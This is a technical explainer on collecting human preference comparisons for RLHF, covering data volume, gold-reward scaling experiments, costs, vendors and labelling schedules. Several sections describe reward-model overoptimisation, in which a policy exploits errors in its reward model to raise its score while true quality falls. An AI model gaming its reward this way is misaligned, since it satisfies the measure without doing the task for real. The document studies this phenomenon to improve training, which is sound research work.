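Even the method of averaging the loss affects the model's behaviour. Lambert compares a response of four tokens with one of seven. Averaging within each response first gives each token a weight of 1/4 in the short response and 1/7 in the long one. A bad response is therefore penalised less per token if it is long, which can encourage long, bad responses. Averaging over all tokens in the batch avoids this but gives long responses more influence overall.

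Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Whitening lowered the share of comparisons that their models won, but it also made the summaries shorter. When the summaries were the same length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening.

Whether a run succeeds also depends partly on chance. Huang and colleagues trained each size of model four times, changing only the random seed, and both broken runs were at 1 billion parameters. The reward model of that size may have contributed, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the larger ones. A team that trains a small model only once could therefore abandon good settings or keep bad ones because of the random seed.

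## How many comparisons are needed and what they cost

Teams have trained reward models on anything from a few hundred comparisons to tens of millions:

| Year | Task | Comparisons | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Backflip by a simulated robot | about 900 | A human evaluator |
| 2019 | Continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style (OpenAI) | about 5,000 per style | Scale AI's labellers |
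| 2019 | Summarising news articles or Reddit posts (OpenAI) | up to 60,000 per source | Scale AI's labellers |
| 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts (OpenAI) | 64,832 | Workers from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge |
| 2022 | Helpful and harmless conversation (Anthropic) | over 40,000 for each | Workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| 2022 | Customers' requests (InstructGPT) | 33,000 rankings, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs | About 40 contractors |
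| 2023 | General conversation (Llama 2) | over 1 million | Paid labellers |
| 2025 | General questions, science, code and other languages (HelpSteer3) | about 40,000 | More than 6,400 people, three to five per comparison |
| 2025 | General use (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 26 million | Mostly language models, guided by human labels |

These counts do not all measure the same thing. In Ziegler and colleagues (2019), each comparison was a choice of the best of four texts, so it showed that the winner beat three others. HelpSteer3's 40,000 comparisons took at least 120,000 human judgements. Even counts of the same project's data can differ. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which reused OpenAI's data, reports 92,000.

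### Why the numbers differ so much

Much of the range in the number of comparisons comes from how broad the task is. A reward model for a backflip only has to recognise one movement by one simulated body, while one for a general chatbot has to judge responses about recipes, legal questions and broken code. Comparisons of recipes teach it little about code.

Some judgements are also harder than others. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 judgements were enough for cheerful writing. Labellers preferred the resulting policy to the model without this training for 88% of prompts, and a policy trained on 20,000 judgements beat the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time. GPT-2 had presumably already learned to tell cheerful text from gloomy text, so the reward model only had to learn which of the two people wanted. A good summary is much harder to recognise, because it has to be accurate,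 cover the important points and leave out the rest.

Label noise increases the number of comparisons needed, but a simple task remains easy to learn. In the cheerful-writing task, 5,000 labels were enough, even though Scale AI's labellers picked the same text as the researchers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

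The number of comparisons needed also depends on how hard the team will optimise the policy. A long PPO run takes the policy further from text that labellers have seen than choosing the best of a few responses does. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy to summarise Reddit posts using 60,000 judgements collected throughout training, and another using 60,000 judgements of the original model's responses. The first beat the second 64% of the time. For cheerful writing, where the policy had less to learn, the two approaches worked equally well.

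The number of comparisons needed also depends on the goal, because beating the untrained model takes much less data than getting all the possible improvement. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with a program that scored how positive a text was. The policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's judgements to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores.

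A better reward model sometimes reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a simulated robot that learned a double backflip, a harder trick than the one from 2017, from 300 human judgements. Its reward model took earlier movement into account, so it could keep track of the rotations. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed to teach the trick. More labels probably wouldn't have fixed that, because no single moment shows how many rotations came before it.

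### Experiments with a gold reward model

To find out how much data is enough, a team would ideally train many reward models on different amounts of data, optimise a policy against each one and have people judge all the results. This would take an enormous number of human judgements, so a gold-reward experiment uses a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of responses. The team trains smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels and optimises a policy against a proxy. The gold model then scores the policy's responses, which shows whether they have improved by its standard.

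The method makes "true" quality easy to measure, but only by defining it as the gold model's score. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, a policy that learns to write long answers counts as a success. The gold model's scores also lack the errors that people make when they are tired or misread a prompt.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first large study of this kind and is now mostly of historical interest. It used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, and held out 10% of them for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion.

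The gold score rose and then fell, as is typical of over-optimisation. For best-of-N sampling, the improvement followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The number α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation eats into the improvement. The gain is highest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best possible gain is 1.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Halving β doubles the best possible gain. Larger proxies had better values of α and β, so they supported more optimisation before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

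Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, d(α − β ln d). It used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL value for one method is a poor guide to the other. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

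Larger policies gained less from optimisation, probably because they started out better, but they did not over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models did not seem to need less data to pass that threshold, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to this experiment.

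Gao and colleagues also tested whether reward models trained on the small datasets failed only because training was too short. Training four times on the same data instead of once didn't change the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

A simple calculation in the same paper helps explain why better reward models matter. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed. When the policy raises the proxy's score, the share of the increase that is real equals

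variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is real. More comparisons should reduce the noise and raise that share. Under these assumptions, true quality could never fall as the proxy's score rises. It did fall in the experiments, so the proxy's errors must have included more than random noise, such as a systematic tendency to overrate some responses.

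### What ten times the data buys

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, using newer models. The gold model was Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from another Qwen3 model. For the test, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, picked responses using the proxy and scored them with the gold model.

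Their theory treats post-training as choosing from a pool of responses whose quality varies at random. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of them are useful for any one prompt. Even a policy that used the data perfectly could therefore only pick the best of at most 2pM useful responses.

The best response in a larger pool is better, but the gains soon shrink as the pool grows. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 random responses is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.51 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.24, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. For large pools, this distance above the mean is roughly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the pool's size.

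The policy's distance from its starting model sets a second limit. If K is the KL divergence that the team allows and σ is the standard deviation of quality, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities determines the limit. A team with plenty of data cannot use all of it if K is small, and a large K risks over-optimisation when data is scarce. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow like the logarithm of pM. Ten times the data would then support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-N sampling means choosing from roughly ten times as many responses.

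The experiments matched the predicted shape. For each dataset size the researchers took the highest gold score that any amount of best-of-N sampling reached, and fitted

best gain = a + b√(ln M).

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for a straight line. It also fit well for the larger proxies and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled responses by their scores. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the formula still explained around 95% of the variation.

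The paper doesn't list the fitted values of a and b, but the shape alone is enough to compare one increase in data with another:

| Increase in comparisons | New comparisons needed | Share of the whole improvement between 600 and 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 5,400 | 41% |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | 54,000 | 36% |
| 60,000 to 300,000 | 240,000 | 23% |

The second tenfold increase therefore helps almost as much as the first, but it needs ten times as many new comparisons. A team with 6,000 comparisons has good reason to collect more, but one with 60,000 may gain more from checking its labels or training a better reward model.

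The data clearly show diminishing returns, ruling out both the straight line and the √M curve, but the exact formula is less certain. A plain logarithm, in which every tenfold increase adds the same amount, fitted the smallest proxy nearly as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

There are also two reasons not to apply the curve directly to a human dataset. First, Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Human datasets usually have at most a few comparisons per prompt. A team with 6,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt, might do considerably better than one with 6,000 comparisons on 20 prompts. Second, they used the gold model to find the best amount of sampling for each proxy, which a team without a gold model can't do. They did not test human labels or train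 a policy, leaving both to future work.

Stiennon and colleagues, using real labellers, found that each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, ten times the data would add just under 4 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points. The effect on policies is harder to see. In the Reddit experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a policy trained on 60,000 judgements beat one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but it lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of cases. The extra 30,000 judgements are unlikely to have made the policy worse. The researchers trained only one policy for each amount of data, and differences between training runs probably outweighed the benefit of more labels.

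A small human dataset can even make a newer model worse. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained the base model Qwen-2.5-7B on the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020. They first had it imitate the preferred summaries, then used DPO. A language model judged how often its summaries beat the preferred ones in the test data:

| Comparisons | Share of comparisons won |
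|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

The model needed about 6,000 comparisons just to get back to where it had started. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The age of the data may also have contributed to the drop, since a model from 2024 was learning to imitate summaries from 2020 or earlier. Two other base models, which could hardly summarise beforehand, showed no such drop. They stayed close to zero with up to 769 comparisons and improved sharply with 10,000. These experiments used DPO, so the numbers may differ for a separate reward model and PPO. Still, a team that can afford only a few hundred human comparisons should probably use them for testing.

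### Choosing data instead of adding more

All of these curves assume that new comparisons resemble the old ones, but a large public collection may have little to do with the task. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They tested it on science, mathematics and coding questions whose answers had been judged by qualified people or automatic checks. Its loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.69 expected from guessing.

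Their remedy is to give every comparison a weight. A comparison with weight 2 counts twice in the loss, and one with weight 0 doesn't count at all. Finding good weights requires a small target set of trustworthy comparisons from the field that matters. The method trains a reward model with equal weights, measures its loss on the target set and calculates how a small change to each weight would have changed that loss. It then adjusts the weights and trains again. After several rounds, the loss on separate test questions fell from 0.663 to 0.557, which means the probability the reward model gave to the better response being preferred rose from about 52% to about 57% (as a geometric mean). That is a large improvement without changing any of the 155,577 comparisons, but the reward model, which had only 0.5 billion parameters, was still fairly weak.

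The result partly supports the idea that selection can replace volume. Driss and colleagues also tried methods that keep only the most useful comparisons. The best of these reached a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting the whole pool in the same experiment. The loss rose sharply when the methods kept only a small share of the data. The comparisons they kept tended to be ones where people had preferred the longer response, so the reward model may have learned to rely on length. A team that wants to discard most of its data should check for this problem.

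Weighting also doesn't remove the need for good new labels. The target set for the main result had 6,796 comparisons. In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether a team with some scientific comparisons should use them as a target or add them to the training data. At every budget, keeping 250 as the target and training on the rest worked best. A team that buys a few thousand expert comparisons can therefore benefit more from them by setting aside a few hundred as the target.

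Driss and colleagues also mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The reward model got worse when these made up a large share of the data, but weighting restored its performance in almost all cases. Mixing human labels with labels from a language model helped only with weighting. Without it, 45,000 human comparisons alone worked better than the same number plus 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

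Finding the weights takes several training runs, which would be expensive for a large reward model. But weights the researchers found with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a simple rule that calculates a weight from the text of a comparison, and a rule learned from about 45,000 human comparisons still worked on the full collection. Several of the researchers work at Arena, which supplied the data, so an independent test on another company's comparisons would be useful.

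Human labels do not guarantee quality either. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human dataset produced substantially worse models than another, and that removing duplicates and restricting the data to the relevant subjects did not close the gap. Before paying for more data, a team can train on equal-sized samples from each of its sources and compare the results.

### The price of one comparison

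Banerjee and colleagues estimate that ordinary crowdwork costs $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison, and they use $1.30 in their own calculations. For their 2022 work at Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 samples according to the paper, or about 45,000 in the public version. Banerjee and colleagues divide $60,000 by each count to get the range.

This estimate is rough. The total is a minimum and covers only payments to workers. But Ganguli and colleagues asked people to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour, so each sample was a whole conversation. If a conversation contains several choices between replies, each choice cost less than $1.30. Wages have also changed since 2022.

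Data-labelling vendors rarely publish what they charge for a comparison, and the price depends heavily on the task. According to Lambert's textbook, a human comparison costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. The higher figure is sensible for planning when the vendor has to screen people, train them on detailed instructions and check their work. Feedback from a language model costs around a cent or two.

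Expert comparisons have no standard price, but wages and time give an estimate. A specialist who earns $90 an hour and needs 20 minutes to check two answers costs $30 per comparison, before the vendor's charge. If the task takes five minutes, the cost is $7.50. These wages and times are assumed, and a team can replace them with its own after a trial batch of 50 comparisons. A trial is worth doing because the time needed varies much more than the wage.

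### A budget for 50,000 comparisons

The budget below compares crowdwork at $1.30 with vendor work at $10. It includes more than one label for each comparison because a team also has to measure agreement and test the policy. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of the questions, adding four labels to each. The last item is the test of five checkpoints with 300 comparisons each.

| Item | Labels | At $1.30 | At $10 |
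|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each comparison | 50,000 | $65,000 | $500,000 |
| Four extra labels for 5% of them | 10,000 | $13,000 | $100,000 |
| Human tests of five checkpoints | 1,500 | $1,950 | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **61,500** | **$79,950** | **$615,000** |

Neither column includes the cost of the researchers who write the instructions and read the results, or of comparisons that the team later discards. Collecting three labels for every comparison, the minimum for HelpSteer3, would raise the first item to $195,000 in one column and $1.5 million in the other.

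Vendor labels cost about 7.7 times as much here, so each one needs to be worth about 7.7 crowd labels. Under the rule of thumb for noisy labels, one label from somebody who is never wrong is worth four from people who are right 75% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify paying $10 for everyday requests that crowdworkers can judge reasonably well, though it does for a difficult question about tax law. If crowdworkers are right only 60% of the time, a perfect label is worth 25 of theirs, and if they are guessing, no number of their labels will help. A team can therefore save money by sending everyday prompts to crowdworkers and difficult ones to experts.

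At $1.30 per comparison, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 costs about $7,000, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 costs about $70,000. Another tenfold increase would cost about $700,000 and, if the curve from the gold-reward experiments continued, would bring a slightly smaller improvement than the previous one.

### Compute beside labels

Ouyang and colleagues measure the compute for the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a whole day:

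| Training run | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 |
| PPO with pretraining text | 60 |

The two later stages together take 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. To estimate roughly what they would cost on newer hardware, suppose an H100 GPU achieves 0.3 petaflop/s in practice and rents for $2.50 an hour. The 64.9 petaflop/s-days would then take about 5,200 GPU-hours and cost about $13,000. Generating text uses GPUs less efficiently, so 0.1 petaflop/s may be more realistic, which would raise the cost to about $39,000. Both figures are below the $65,000 for 50,000 labels from crowdworkers, and far below the vendor's price.

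These are the costs of one successful run. A team also has to train the reward model and try different values of β and the learning rate, which can easily multiply the cost. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days, equal to five days on 64 GPUs. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a lot of the researchers' own. InstructGPT's figures also leave out the large runs on verifiable rewards that a reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1 goes through. For preference training alone, human labels will probably be one of the largest expenses for a small team that buys them.

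### Buying labels, and the people who make them

Large developers spend far more than the budget above. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the cost of data for fine-tuning a leading model at more than $10 million. The essay appeared after the release of Llama 3.1 in 2024, when language models had begun to replace people for simpler work. Basic written instructions were fairly cheap, but a scientific report was extremely expensive. Thomas Scialom, one of Meta's post-training leads, said he would spend his entire data budget on preferences and RLHF rather than written instructions.

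New customers can have difficulty getting a contract with a vendor. Lambert compares it to getting Nvidia's best GPUs, where reputation and personal connections matter. Well-known laboratories may get discounts on their first batches, while newcomers wait or turn to younger vendors. He has heard several times of vendors that delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Some contracts also forbid customers to publish the data or models, so a team with an open project has to check for this before signing.

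Quality is also hard to verify. A labeller can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict, and the customer then pays human prices for AI feedback. Interconnects calls this a growing risk for the industry, and estimates that even experienced laboratories spend millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a finished model.

Prices have risen partly because the work has become more specialised. When any fluent reader could compare two answers, vendors could hire wherever wages were low. Checking a proof or a medical answer requires people with other well-paid options, and vendors have recruited more of them in the United States and other Western countries. Lambert expects these workers to receive much of the extra money, because they are contractors who can leave for a competitor. He describes vendors' margins as small, but some customers avoid them by employing labellers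 themselves, as Google has done. This also gives customers more control over the labellers' training and instructions.

Workers often do not know who they are working for. Scale AI recruits people for language work through a subsidiary called Outlier and for image work through another called Remotasks, while its competitor Surge AI uses DataAnnotation. Lambert suspects that the separate names help to hide the companies' intentions. Workers may also not know which developer will use their labels. One contractor interviewed by The Information learned that the project was for Google's Bard chatbot at a session in Texas, where about 50 Scale AI workers spent days writing and reviewing responses.

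Conditions abroad have been much worse. In 2023, workers in the Philippines told The Washington Post that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay after they had finished tasks. Lambert also refers to poor working conditions among Scale AI's overseas workforce. Unreliable pay is unfair to workers and likely to damage the data, since workers who may not be paid for careful work have good reason to rush. A customer can ask the vendor what labellers earn per hour, whether they are paid for tasks that reviewers reject, and how long a typical comparison takes, since labellers who spend 30 seconds on two long legal responses can't be reading them.

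## Why a first run takes weeks

A team with the money for 50,000 comparisons still can't have a finished model next week, because nearly every step needs something that an earlier step produces. PPO needs a reward model, the reward model needs comparisons, and labellers need instructions and a model whose responses they can compare. A team on its first run starts with none of these:

| Step | What it waits for | Whether money shortens it |
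|---|---|---|
| Find a vendor or recruit labellers | A budget and a list of fields to cover | Partly, since vendors favour large customers |
| Agree terms | Lawyers and managers on both sides | Very little |
| Write instructions | Decisions about what counts as a better response | Very little |
| Calibrate | Draft instructions, an interface and a model that answers prompts | A little |
| Label in batches | Calibrated labellers | Yes, while suitable people are available |
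| Train and check the reward model | A usable batch and working code | A little, but this step is already short |
| Run reinforcement learning | A reward model that passes its checks | Partly, since more GPUs allow several runs at once |
| Evaluate | Checkpoints, and people to compare them | Partly |
| Correct the instructions and repeat | Evaluation results, and researchers who read the responses | Very little |

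### Which steps money can shorten

Vendors have a limited number of suitable labellers, and Lambert reports that customers have to book work in popular fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Vendors schedule labellers much as AI laboratories schedule GPUs, so a customer whose model isn't ready can't always postpone the work. Customers with large budgets move up the queue, but more money can't quickly increase the number of qualified labellers.

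Spending more money does little to speed up writing the labelling instructions. If two researchers disagree about whether the model should refuse a risky request, they have to settle the question before labellers can apply the answer consistently. The team may then find from the calibration batch that labellers misread a rule, and have to rewrite the rule and calibrate again.

A team can do a lot of other preparation while it waits for a contract. It can collect written responses for SFT, because these don't depend on the current version of the model. Lambert says buying them is less urgent for this reason. The team can also test its reward-model code on public comparisons. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started SFT with public instruction data, and it trained its first reward models on public comparisons while it was still collecting its own.

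A single reinforcement learning run doesn't take long, and more GPUs make it faster. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, one PPO iteration took about 330 seconds and a run had 200 to 400 iterations, so a run lasted 18 to 37 hours. The iterations have to run in order because each uses the policy that the previous one produced. A first attempt takes longer because the team has to try several settings, though with enough GPUs it can try them at the same time.

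### A labelling schedule

Suppose 40 labellers each work 20 hours a week and need five minutes for a comparison. Each of them makes 12 comparisons an hour, so together they produce 40 × 20 × 12 = 9,600 a week. In general,

weeks = (comparisons × minutes per comparison) / (60 × labellers × hours per week).

For 50,000 comparisons this gives 250,000/48,000, or 5.2 weeks. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

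| Assumptions | Weeks of labelling |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.2 |
| 80 labellers | 2.6 |
| Ten minutes per comparison | 10.4 |
| Four extra labels for 5% of the comparisons, to measure agreement | 6.3 |
| Output at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full rate in the first three weeks | 6.7 |
| The same slow start, with half of the first two batches discarded | 7.1 |

Doubling the number of labellers halves the labelling time but does not shorten the other steps. It may lengthen the earlier ones, because the team has to recruit, screen and calibrate 40 more people.

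Meta's figures suggest that a slow start is realistic. The company received 5,561 comparisons in the first week and 249,356 in the fourteenth and last, and the first seven weeks supplied only 20% of the total. Its researchers say they kept adding labellers, who worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the tasks. At the pace assumed above, the last week's comparisons alone would have needed more than 1,000 people.

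Evaluation also takes up labellers' time. Working four hours a day, the 40 labellers can make the 1,500 judgements needed to test five checkpoints in less than a day. Meta's final comparison with ChatGPT used about 4,200 prompts with three labellers each, or roughly 12,500 judgements, which would take the same 40 people 1.3 weeks.

### Lambert's contract at Hugging Face

Lambert's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, bought comparisons for the models it was training. According to his account in Interconnects, the vendor delivered weekly batches for six weeks, with more data in the later ones. The team planned to use the first weeks for further calibration and hoped the data would be improving its model by week four or five.

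That didn't happen. This was the team's first attempt to train on human preferences, and its RLHF training could not yet turn the data into meaningful gains on its evaluations. The deliveries continued anyway, so in the last weeks the team had to keep collecting comparisons of responses from models it had little confidence in.

Lambert's textbook describes six weeks as a typical delivery period and gives an example timeline for a smaller contract of about $500,000. He expects customers to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and he gives the same account of a typical contract of this size in *Lecture 8*. He doesn't say what Hugging Face paid or how much of its data it discarded. At $10 per comparison, $500,000 would buy 50,000 comparisons, or about 8,300 a week for six weeks, close to what the 40 labellers in the schedule could produce.

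The early batches are smaller and help the vendor and the customer agree on what they want, so discarding them is less wasteful than it sounds. But they help only if the customer can quickly tell the vendor what is wrong with them. If a team needs three weeks to get its reward model working, half of a six-week contract has passed before the team can report whether the comparisons are any good, and labellers may have repeated the same mistake the whole time. Lambert says that data that doesn't fit easily into an existing pipeline often goes stale and is wasted.

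He advises teams to have a robust post-training recipe before buying any comparisons. This is difficult on a first run, because a team can't fully test a recipe for human comparisons without having some. Training a reward model and a policy on public comparisons first avoids part of the problem. The team should then at least know that its code works, so it can look for the cause of a poor result in the new data.

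This is one practitioner's account of one contract, and the explanation for the failure is his own. The labels may also have been poor, and he reports no test that would separate the two causes. He expects buying data to become more automated and efficient. His account is more useful as a description of what can go wrong than as a forecast that every first contract will take six weeks and achieve little. Lambert says that a team has plenty of time to learn from the data and improve its model after deliveries end, but by then it can't request comparisons of the improved model's responses under the same contract.

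### Why comparisons go stale

A comparison becomes less useful when the policy stops writing responses like the two the labeller saw, even though the judgement is still correct. For example, an early model might often name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and labellers would prefer the responses that named Canberra. The reward model learns to score Canberra higher, and the policy soon gives the right answer nearly every time. Its responses now differ in other ways, such as how much history they include, and the old comparisons may contain little information about those differences.

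The reward model also tends to be less reliable for very good responses. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that the responses being compared come from the initial model and mostly deserve low scores. The reward model is therefore trained on few excellent responses, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest.

Bai and colleagues measured how much a policy exploits errors in its reward model by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores matched closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The experiment may underestimate the problem, since reward models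 trained on similar data can share errors that this test would not detect.

The remedy is on-policy data: comparisons between responses from the current version of the model. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), this reduces the mismatch between the responses the reward model was trained on and the ones it now has to score. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data use the term loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Comparisons of responses from last month's checkpoint may therefore still be useful, and are probably a better fit than comparisons of responses from another company's model.

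Old comparisons can still have some value. In each round described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had so far, but used only the latest batches when it trained the policy with DPO. A reward model has to recognise bad responses as well as good ones, so it still learns something from old comparisons. DPO changes the probabilities of the particular responses in the data, so it probably gains less from responses that the policy no longer writes.

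A first run can work with stale comparisons, though they limit how far the model can improve. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from SFT models, and people still clearly preferred the final policy. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, fresh judgements helped with summaries but made no difference for cheerful writing. Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

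Collecting comparisons in batches reduces the benefit of hiring a very large number of labellers. With 400 people, the 50,000 comparisons would take less than three working days, but they would all be between responses from the same SFT model. Five batches of 10,000 take longer because the team has to train between them, but every batch after the first can compare responses from an improved model.

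### Weekly updates at Anthropic

For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues regularly gave their labellers new RLHF models to talk to. Each round, they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch, instead of continuing from the previous week's versions. RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, so they offered labellers several versions at once. This kept the data more diverse and showed which version people preferred.

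The weekly models produced 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained with this extra data to one trained without it. But that test wasn't entirely fair, because the newer policy had about 20% more data and better training settings.

The researchers therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from best-of-N sampling and 15,000 from the weekly RLHF models. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, although the researchers show the size of the difference only in a chart.

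This is good evidence that comparisons of better models are more useful than the same number of old ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, since only a third of the mixture came from them and some of the benefit may have come from the best-of-N responses. Bai and colleagues also think their labellers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons more accurate.

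The later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with labellers on 74% of test comparisons from the earliest models, 70% from best-of-N sampling and 67% from the weekly RLHF models. It had trained on all three kinds of data, so a lack of fresh examples probably doesn't fully explain the drop. As the model improves, the two responses in each comparison become more alike, and labellers also find it harder to choose between them.

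### Meta's fourteen batches

Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. Its researchers warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, so they thought it important to collect comparisons of the latest models' responses before each new round of policy training.

Meta collected comparisons from labellers every week, but its paper names only five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. If Meta spaced them evenly over the 14 weeks, a new version appeared about every three weeks. A team can therefore collect comparisons every week without giving labellers a new policy each time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both Anthropic and Meta as repeating RLHF weekly, but for Meta that description fits the labelling, not the named versions.

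For most of the project, Meta also used a simpler training method called rejection sampling, which is best-of-N sampling followed by fine-tuning on the selected responses. It used only this method up to V4, then added PPO. A team that hasn't yet got PPO working could use rejection sampling for its first rounds.

Labellers also moved from fairly simple prompts to more complex ones over time. The share of comparisons in which they were unsure or saw only a negligible difference rose sharply, while the share with a clear winner fell. Later batches were larger, partly because Meta had more labellers, but each comparison may have contained less information.

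Llama 2's measured improvement depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored it above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from V3 onwards. GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's labels, gave Llama 2 a smaller advantage but still chose the final version more than 60% of the time. In the human evaluation of helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest, so the two were about equal. The prompts for that evaluation included no coding or reasoning.

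These results don't isolate the benefit of fresh comparisons. Meta had more data and a better reward model for each version than for the one before, and it changed the training method near the end. It did not report a version trained on an equal number of old comparisons, so Anthropic's smaller experiment is better evidence on this point.

Llama 3 followed a similar cycle in 2024. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and SFT data using its latest models, and it made the prompts harder as the model improved. More recent schedules are difficult to find. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies how repeated rounds of training affect a model, but it uses a gold model instead of labellers, so it can't show how long a team would wait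 for them.

### How long the next round takes

The estimates below, in working days, compare a first run with a later round. The labelling times come from the schedule for 40 people, and the two days for a later reinforcement learning run are based on Meta's 18 to 37 hours. The other estimates are assumptions for a small team that does one step at a time.

| Step | First run, 50,000 comparisons | Later round, 5,000 comparisons |
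|---|---|---|
| Vendor and terms | 15 | 0 |
| Prompts and instructions | 10 | 1 |
| Calibration | 5 | 0 |
| Labelling | 26 | 3 |
| Reward model | 3 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **72** | **8** |

Under these assumptions, the first run takes a little over 14 weeks. Doubling the labellers would save 13 days, or 18% of the total.

The method itself requires some of this time, because somebody has to decide what a good response is and read thousands of pairs, and the policy can't train against the reward model until that model exists. Other delays depend on the organisation. A company that employs its own labellers could avoid the 15 days needed to arrange a vendor and a contract, and a team with tested settings might need two days for reinforcement learning instead of ten. With both advantages, the first run would still take 49 days. With 80 labellers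 as well, it would take 36, or just over seven weeks.

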